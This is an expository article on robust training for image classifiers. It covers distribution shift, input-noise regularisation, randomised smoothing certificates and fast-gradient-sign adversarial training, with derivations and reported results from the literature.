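# Training on synthesised perturbations to make learned predictors robust: random noise, adversarial training and domain-adversarial training

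## What it means to train on perturbed data

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that a computer fits to examples, such as chest X-rays paired with physicians' diagnoses. Its accuracy often falls when it is used on inputs that differ from those examples. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes medical-imaging models that may fail on scans from a new hospital and driving models that may fail in unfamiliar light.

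Researchers have tried to prevent such failures by altering the training data so that it includes some variation the predictor may encounter in use. They add random noise to the inputs, add noise computed to make the current model err, or generate whole synthetic scenes. Domain-adversarial training is usually grouped with these methods, although it changes the internal features that a neural network computes from the inputs rather than the inputs themselves. All of these methods raise the question of how the changes made in training must relate to the differences that appear later.

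### Learning from a fixed distribution

Supervised learning starts from pairs $(x, y)$, an input and its label, which come from some probability distribution $P$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. The aim is a predictor with a low expected risk,

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

but nobody knows $P$. The learner has only a sample of $n$ examples, and can compute the average loss over those:

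$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor that minimises this average. It is the usual baseline for methods intended to improve robustness.

ERM assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same $P$. If a predictor $f$ is fixed in advance, its average training loss then approaches its expected risk as $n$ grows. The guarantee is weaker when $f$ is chosen because it does well on the sample. The average training loss depends on $f$ only at the $n$ training points, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that a large network can minimise it by memorising them.

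Under a distribution shift, test examples come from a different distribution $Q$, and a low average loss under $P$ need not mean a low one under $Q$. Every remedy assumes something about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, because without some such restriction the problem has no solution. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. Unlabelled test pictures would look the same as before, so no method could detect the change, let alone correct for it.

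### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from $p(x)$ in training to $q(x)\neq p(x)$ at test time, but the right answer for any given input does not change, so $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs and then tested only on cartoons.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change, $q(y)\neq p(y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, then used during an outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms, but a patient who has them is now more likely to have pneumonia. For illustration, suppose that 90% of pneumonia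 patients cough, and 10% of everyone else. A cough then implies a 0.9% chance of pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and a 32% chance when it is 5%.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use "conditional shift" to mean a change in $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within a class. Wiles and colleagues mention hospitals whose equipment stains cell images differently. Tumours and healthy tissue both look different in the new hospital, even if the share of patients with cancer is the same.

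These categories overlap. A cartoon cat does not look like a photographed cat, so the cartoon example changes $p(x\mid y)$ as well as $p(x)$, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists both as changing under covariate shift. Covariate shift also requires that the old labelling rule, $p(y\mid x)$, remain valid. When $p(y\mid x)$ changes too, the usual term is concept shift. The textbook's example is the names for soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

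A changed spurious correlation is a special case of conditional shift with its own literature. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, define it by splitting the input $x=(x^c,x^s)$ into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. The distribution of the core features given the label stays the same, $p(x^c\mid y)=q(x^c\mid y)$, while that of the spurious features changes, $p(x^s\mid y)\neq q(x^s\mid y)$.

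To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Sagawa and colleagues used empirical risk minimisation (ERM) to train a standard image network that classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new pictures in the same mixture as the training set, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that relies on the background and memorises the few exceptions would produce these results, and its training would still be a success by ERM's measure, the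 average loss on the training set.

### The template: average loss or worst loss

Training on perturbed data takes each example $(x,y)$ and produces altered versions of $x$ that all keep the label $y$. Call the alteration $\delta$ and the result $x+\delta$, though $\delta$ may equally stand for a rotation, a blur or a new background. Something has to limit it. The limit can be a perturbation set $\Delta$, for example every way of moving each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. It can also be a probability distribution $\nu$ over perturbations, such as Gaussian noise of a given strength. The model then minimises either the average loss over the perturbations,

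$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\,[\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)],$$

or the worst loss over them,

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i).$$

The average form is called vicinal risk minimisation because it replaces each training point with a small neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues explain that using a Gaussian neighbourhood amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs. The worst-case form is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as a saddle-point problem in which an inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer minimisation fits the model to the perturbed data.

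Minimising the average loss over perturbations and minimising the worst-case loss can favour different models. Suppose an image has three permitted perturbations. Model A has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.2 on them, and model B has losses of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. Model A has the lower average loss (0.80 against 0.87), but model B has the lower worst-case loss (1.0 against 2.2).

The worst-case loss over a set of perturbations is an upper bound on the average loss over that set, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, make this point for uniform noise. The guarantee is weaker in practice. Finding the worst perturbation for a deep network is a nonconvex maximisation problem, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, so training uses an approximation that may miss it. Worst-case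 training can also be too conservative. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposes a compromise that requires correct predictions on most perturbations and tolerates errors on a small share of them.

Both forms copy the label of every example, so they address changes in the inputs but leave the class proportions unchanged. Adding noise to X-rays, for example, will not teach a model that pneumonia has become fifty times as common. For label shift, Lipton and colleagues instead weight each training example by $q(y)/p(y)$.

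### The two premises

The template rests on two premises: that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, and that the perturbations resemble the shift to come.

Each perturbed input keeps the label of the original. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points, which is safe only if the points are close enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to $\varepsilon=0.25$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and nearly all are close to one end or the other, so inked and blank pixels stay at least about 0.5 apart. People can still read the digits easily. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a perturbation could move every pixel to 0.5. Images of all ten digits could then become the same grey square, and worst-case training would have to fit ten different labels to one input, on which no model could do better than guess.

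Training on perturbations that keep the label may still do little for robustness. In another MNIST experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, then tested it on perturbations of the same size that they had computed to raise the loss. The network misclassified 86.2% of them, compared with 89.4% for training without noise and 17.9% for training on computed perturbations. Random noise helped so little because its expected effect on any weighted sum of the pixels is zero, as the changes tend to cancel, whereas a computed perturbation changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

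Sometimes the perturbations in training resemble those at test time by construction. Some defences add random noise to a model at test time, and *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) warns that this severely reduces the accuracy of a model trained without the noise, because the noise is a distribution shift. Adding the same noise during training makes the training and test distributions match again.

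More often, somebody knows what kind of change to expect but not its exact form. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) compares four training methods on digits slanted sideways (sheared). The only method that accounted for the shear had higher accuracy and higher formally verified robustness than the other three, which included ERM and adversarial training within a norm budget. This is a small test on simple images, but the result is consistent with the view of Wiles and colleagues that augmentation helps to the extent that it approximates the process that produces the real images. The benefit may not extend much further, since according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), each choice of perturbation set can guarantee robustness to only one narrow type of perturbation.

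Whole synthetic scenes carry the same risk. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on further images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to rely on it. The book names no company and gives no figures, so this is an anecdote. The mechanism resembles the one in Waterbirds, except that here the synthetic data introduced a spurious feature of their own.

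Ordinary augmentation uses changes expected at test time, such as small translations, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues note that the perturbations computed for adversarial training are unlikely to occur naturally. The assumption that these perturbations resemble test-time changes is reasonable if the model will face an attacker with the same budget. If the model will be used in a new hospital, only an experiment can show whether the assumption holds. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, treat adversarially altered text, text from new domains and text without the usual dataset biases all as covariate shift, but they also cite methods that help on one of these and hurt on another, so the shared definition does not settle the question.

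### Perturbing once or at every step

The simplest procedure is to generate the altered copies before training, add them to the dataset and apply plain ERM to the result. This works for random noise, though many implementations draw new noise at every step. Redrawing gives a better estimate of the average over $\nu$ and leaves the network no fixed noisy copies to memorise, but the noise distribution stays the same throughout training.

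Computed noise goes out of date during training because the perturbation that most raises the loss depends on the model's weights, which change at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recompute their perturbations throughout training with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step approximation to the worst case that takes little compute. They give the clean and perturbed losses equal weight. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) counts adversarial training as a form of vicinal risk minimisation, alongside ordinary augmentation. This is fair, provided the neighbourhood is understood to change with the model.

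The effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on which network it was computed against. Perturbations that Goodfellow and colleagues computed against an ordinary network caused 89.4% error on that network, while those computed against an adversarially trained network caused only 40.9% error on the ordinary one. On the adversarially trained network, the ordinary network's perturbations caused 19.6% error, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed against it directly. The one-step method had therefore missed some harmful perturbations within its size limit.

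### Two meanings of "adversarial"

For each example, adversarial training searches within the budget for noise that raises the loss of the model being trained. Domain-adversarial training uses a second neural network as the adversary instead of a perturbation. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train a feature extractor, which turns an input into internal features, together with two classifiers that use those features. The label predictor learns the task. The domain classifier learns to tell whether an input came from the source domain, which supplies the labelled training data, or from the target domain, where the predictor will be used. Through gradient reversal, the feature extractor learns to make the domain classifier fail while keeping the label predictor accurate.

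The citations are also confusing, because Ian Goodfellow was the first author of two relevant papers in 2014 and "Goodfellow et al. 2014" can mean either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is the right reference for noise computed against a model. The other paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic samples and a second is trained to tell them from real data. When Ganin and colleagues cite "Goodfellow et al. (2014)" as a related idea, they mean the paper on generative networks, which also measures the difference between two distributions by how well a classifier can separate them.

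Domain-adversarial training only loosely fits the template of training on perturbed examples. In its original form, it uses labelled examples from the source domain and real, unlabelled examples from the target domain, with no noise added to the inputs. Developers therefore don't have to guess how the inputs will change. This setting is called domain adaptation, and it requires target data before training ends. A developer preparing a model for hospitals not yet chosen has no such data, and learning without it is called domain generalisation. Synthetic data can still serve as the source domain. Ganin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns from synthetic images, which can be abundant and fully labelled, and then has to work on real ones.

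## Random noise added to the training inputs

The simplest way to perturb the training data is to add fresh random noise $\delta$ to each input at every step. Informally, the noise smears out each training point, which makes it harder to fit the network exactly to single points. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed mathematically that if the noise is small, training on noisy inputs acts much like training on clean inputs with a penalty on the slope of the network's output.

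### Bishop's derivation

Take a network with one output $f(x)$, a target $y$ and the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The noise has mean zero, its components are uncorrelated, and each has variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

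Putting this into the loss and keeping terms up to second order in $\delta$ gives

$$\tfrac12(f-y)^2+(f-y)\sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+\tfrac12(f-y)\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the last two, only the products with $i=j$ survive, and each contributes $\sigma^2$:

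$$\tfrac12(f-y)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(f-y)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

(Bishop's printed formula has a further factor of ½ on the last term. This looks like a slip, and his conclusion does not depend on it.)

The middle term penalises steep slopes. The last term multiplies the error by the curvature, so it can take either sign, and a training procedure that used the formula directly could push it down without limit. Bishop removes it by looking at the best possible fit. Under squared loss, the best prediction at $x$ is the average label there, $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, and small noise moves this optimum by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the labels that occur at $x$, the factor $f-y$ becomes $f-m$, which near the optimum is itself of order $\sigma^2$. The whole term is then of order $\sigma^4$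 and drops out, which leaves

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2\Big].$$

Penalties on squared derivatives go by the name of Tikhonov regularisation, hence Bishop's title.

The result requires small noise, squared loss, plenty of data, and a model flexible and well trained enough to approximate $m(x)$. Individual labels may still scatter widely around the prediction, as long as their average at each input is close to it. For the cross-entropy loss common in classification, Bishop finds a similar penalty in which each squared slope is divided by $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted probability.

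The weak step is dropping the curvature term. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that the term need not cancel, because it can favour strong curvature if predictions are too high or too low on average. Even a term that is close to zero at the optimum can shift the optimum. Suppose that $y=x^2$ exactly and the inputs are spread evenly over a long interval. Away from the ends, the best fit under noisy training is $x^2+\sigma^2$, while the slope penalty alone gives $x^2+2\sigma^2$. Both leave the slope unchanged, but the slope penalty raises the curve twice as far, so calling the two methods equivalent is too strong unless the function is close to linear.

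In practice, adding input noise and explicitly penalising slope can give similar test errors. Rifai and colleagues trained small networks on the MNIST digits and measured a test error of 1.82% with neither method, 1.33% with Gaussian input noise and 1.31% with the slope penalty. On the USPS digits, each method lowered the error from 5.74% to 4.85%.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, also drop the requirement of small noise, but for a simpler model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. As the number of noisy copies per example grows, training on them becomes equivalent to using a modified activation function and a weighted penalty on the squared weights of the second layer. Their analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and relies on a conjecture that they support with simulations.

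### What the noise costs on a straight line

A one-dimensional case shows when the penalty is worth paying. Let $y=2x$, with inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a line $f(x)=wx$ while adding noise of variance 1 to the inputs. The expected squared error in training is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\delta)-2x)^2\big]=(w-2)^2+w^2.$$

The term $w^2$ is the slope penalty, and it is exact here because a line has no curvature. The minimum is at $w=1$, so training on noisy inputs has halved the slope, even though the true relation is $y=2x$ and the learner had unlimited data.

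| Test inputs | Squared error, slope 2 (clean training) | Squared error, slope 1 (noisy training) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 |
| Noise of variance 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Noise of variance 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean, but with the mean moved from 0 to 3 | 0 | 10 |

If the test inputs carry the same noise as the training inputs, the flatter line halves the error. On clean inputs, it adds error where the steeper line has none. The two lines have equal error when the test noise variance is one third, so training with noise helps only above that level. The last row shows a different kind of covariate shift, which moves the inputs to where $x$ is large. Noisy training does substantial harm there because the flatter line's predictions are off by an amount proportional to $x$.

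The lower test errors on digits are consistent with this. The line was not overfitting, but a network with many weights and limited data does overfit, and a slope penalty can reduce its error on clean test data from the same source. That improvement in ordinary generalisation is only weak evidence about how the network would perform under a shift.

### Noise for learning features, and noise that follows the data

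Noise can also define a training task that needs no labels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into internal features and then reconstructs the input from them. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) corrupts part of the input and trains the network to restore the original. To do this, the network has to learn how the parts of an input depend on one another. The features then serve as the starting point for a classifier, and corrupting the inputs clearly improved results on a suite of classification benchmarks. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010) builds deep networks by training one such layer on top of another. The noise is used to learn features, and the final classifier need not be trained on noisy inputs.

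On one view of denoising, real data lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible inputs, and the network learns to move corrupted points back to it. On this view, ordinary Gaussian noise is wasteful because in a high-dimensional space almost all of it points away from the surface, towards inputs that never occur. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) therefore use the shape of the surface to generate noise in three ways. Tangent noise keeps only the part of a Gaussian vector that is tangent to the surface at the training point. Geodesic noise starts in that tangent direction and moves the same distance along the surface. Brownian noise takes many small random steps along the surface. When they repeat Bishop's calculation for tangent noise, the penalty applies only to the function's slope along the surface, so the function remains free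 to change in other directions.

They tested these on six surfaces in three dimensions, each with a known function to learn. For most surfaces they drew 200 training points, trained a three-layer network with 64 units per layer, and averaged five runs at the best noise level for each method. The clearest result came from the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral. As a multiple of the error without noise, the error was 1.00 with ordinary Gaussian noise, 0.62 with tangent noise, 0.47 with geodesic noise and 0.46 with Brownian noise. Ordinary noise probably did worse because it pushes points towards the next layer of the roll, where the copied label is wrong.

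On the other five surfaces the differences were within the uncertainty of the runs, and on one of them, a thin ring, every kind of noise gave a higher average error than no noise. The experiment also relied on exact formulas for the surfaces, which nobody has for photographs or X-rays. It supports the narrower point that a perturbation should move an input to somewhere the data could plausibly be, at least when the surface is strongly curved.

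### Randomised smoothing

On the straight line, noisy training paid off when the test inputs carried the same noise. Randomised smoothing makes sure that they do, because the predictor adds the noise itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, first train a base classifier $f$ on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. At test time they make many noisy copies of the input, run $f$ on each and take the majority vote. The smoothed classifier is

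$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The vote comes with a guarantee. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the top class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation of Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the prediction of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

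The proof bounds how far an attacker can lower the top class's share of the noisy copies by moving the centre of the cloud. Among all classifiers that return the top class on 90% of the original cloud, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, a move of length $r$ lowers the share to $\Phi(1.28-r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, this is 75% at $r=0.3$ and 50% at $r=0.64$. For every other such classifier, whatever its architecture, the top class keeps at least this share. Since the classifier could have this flat boundary, nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from these probabilities alone.

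A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255 in 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 values in a standard 224-by-224 colour image. The noise that provides this protection has a typical total length of 194, about 300 times the radius. It has to be this large because it spreads over all directions, while an attacker can concentrate the whole change in one. Along any single direction, the noise has a typical size of 0.5, close to the radius.

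In practice $p_A$ is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The procedure took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. It was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy was 67% for the classifier that did best at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one that did best at 3.0. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that past some noise level, the regions of input space assigned to some classes shrink away and the certified radii fall.

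### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on every input. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that an input an attacker has already altered can be certified for the wrong class, and that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations and translations.

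The same holds for most natural shifts, because Euclidean length is a poor measure of how different an image looks. Brightening every pixel value by one hundredth of its range is barely visible, but across 150,000 values the change has a length of 3.9, beyond every radius that Cohen and colleagues tabulate for ImageNet. The classifier may well handle the brighter image, but the certificate does not guarantee this. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) extends the method to other changes by adding the noise to the internal code of a generative network, which produces the altered image. That guarantee covers only changes the generator can produce, so someone still has to anticipate the shift.

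Even as a measure of robustness to small perturbations, the certified radius can mislead when it is averaged over a test set, as many papers do to rank training methods. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average depends far more on easy images than on hard ones. With $\sigma=1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, newer training methods had raised the average from 0.56 to as much as 0.76, but they did worse on hard images than plain Gaussian training.

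### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

The largest gains in certified accuracy have come from removing the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The classifier needs no training on noise because the denoised images resemble its training data. In tests reported in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), this approach reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, compared with the 49% and 37% reported in 2019, though it used much larger networks.

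Those figures are for $\sigma=0.5$. At radius 2.0 the system certifies nothing, because with the 10,000 copies used in the test, even a unanimous vote supports a radius of only about 1.6. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 gives a certified accuracy of 24.0% at radius 2.0 but lowers it to 47.8% at radius 0.5. Sun, Mao and Vechev let a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image, which is valid as long as the choice stays constant within the certified radius. On ImageNet this was a compromise between the two settings, with 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0.

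Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce the computation needed for certification. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with an analytic calculation. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, again without training on noise. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the radius in one pass.

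Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count votes only among the rest, which can also break the guarantee. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, point out that if nine copies in ten are discarded, a 90% majority of the rest is only 9% of all copies, and the standard formula for the radius no longer applies. In one of their examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives a valid radius.

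*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) accepts a weaker guarantee in order to replace the 1,950 passes that certify an ImageNet image with a single pass, plus 50 for the vote. At a radius of 0.14, this certifies 56% of images, against 70% for the full procedure. The guarantee now holds on average, meaning that an attack changes the prediction and the result is still certified on at most 5% of inputs. Setting the threshold requires a sample of unlabelled images from the same distribution as the clean inputs the system will meet. Standard smoothing certifies each image separately and needs no such assumption, so a distribution shift can invalidate the single-pass certificate while leaving the standard one valid.

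## Adversarial training: noise chosen to raise the loss

Adversarial training replaces random noise with perturbations computed from the network. This makes the network far more robust to perturbations within the limits used in training, but it requires much more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed photographs.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on an input whose label stays fixed, and let each of the $n$ input values change by at most $\varepsilon$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is close to a linear function:

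$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term of the sum involves only one $\delta_i$, so each can be maximised separately. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where the slope is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which gives

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)),\qquad L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

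This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It needs one gradient, which the training software can already compute. In Bishop's derivation for random noise, the first-order term averaged to zero and left a penalty proportional to the noise variance. Noise computed from the gradient keeps the first-order term, so for small perturbations it changes the loss much more than random noise does.

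For example, suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, the number in an MNIST digit, with every weight equal to $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. Each pixel can move the sum by $0.25\times0.05=0.0125$. Computed noise gives all these contributions the same sign, so the sum moves by $784\times0.0125=9.8$. If each pixel instead moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by $\sqrt{784}\times0.0125=0.35$. That is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{784}=28$, so random noise would need $\varepsilon=28\times0.25=7$ to have the same effect, but pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

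### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

Logistic regression predicts a label $y\in\{-1,1\}$ from the sign of a score $w^\top x+b$. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, where the margin $M=y(w^\top x+b)$ is positive if the prediction is correct. The worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. That is $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly

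$$\log\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-M}\big).$$

(The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies the $\varepsilon$ term by $y$, so for one of the two classes the perturbation would lower the loss. This looks like a slip.)

The result resembles an L1 penalty, a common way to keep weights small, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Here, though, the term is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades as the margin grows. With the weights of the previous example, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=9.8$. For an input with a margin of 5, the perturbation raises the loss from 0.007 to 4.8. For an input with a margin of 20, the perturbed loss is only 0.00004. An L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.25$ would add 9.8 in both cases. If the model is too simple to reach large margins, the effect of the adversarial term never fades, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that it will worsen the underfitting.

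The difference also appeared in deep networks. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$, but an L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025 and left the network with more than 5% error on the training set.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

For deep networks the method is only an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the clean and the perturbed loss,

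$$\alpha L(x)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(x))\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.5$. This was their first guess, and they did not tune it. The sign function has a derivative of zero wherever it has one, so the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed and takes no account of how it will change once the weights have moved.

Adversarial training cut the error on MNIST digits with computed perturbations from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ reduced it only to 86.2%. Training with changes drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gave an error of 90.4%, slightly worse than training without noise. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the perturbations rather than their size. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the perturbed digits it got wrong.

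Accuracy on clean digits also improved. A network with 1,600 units per layer had a clean error of 1.14% after ordinary training and an average of 0.782% over five runs of adversarial training. Some of this gain may come from a change in when training stopped. The clean validation error had levelled off, so the researchers used the error on perturbed validation digits to decide when to stop. They also describe 0.782% as statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method. Even so, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy here, though it usually has on photographs.

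### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers had first suspected that they are too nonlinear. Their argument begins with the fact that an ordinary digital image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below that size. This is reasonable for tiny perturbation budgets, but it does not cover the MNIST experiments, where $\varepsilon=0.25$ is about 64 brightness levels. The larger budget is justified there because people can still read the digits.

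If the weights have average size $m$, a computed perturbation moves the weighted sum by $\varepsilon mn$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. No pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but in a large image many tiny changes could add up to a big one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the weighted sum also grows in proportion to $n$, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the sum. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

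The objection is sound, because by the formula for logistic regression, a linear classifier errs on a perturbed input when $\varepsilon>M/\|w\|_1$. Both the margin $M$ and $\|w\|_1$ can grow with the number of pixels, so adding pixels does not necessarily make the classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin also construct two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, and changing its decision requires turning the right half grey, which anybody would notice. They argue that adversarial examples appear when the decision boundary lies close to the data because training has tilted it along directions in which the data hardly vary. Their criticism does not affect the factor of 28, which compares computed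 noise with random noise and does not depend on the margin.

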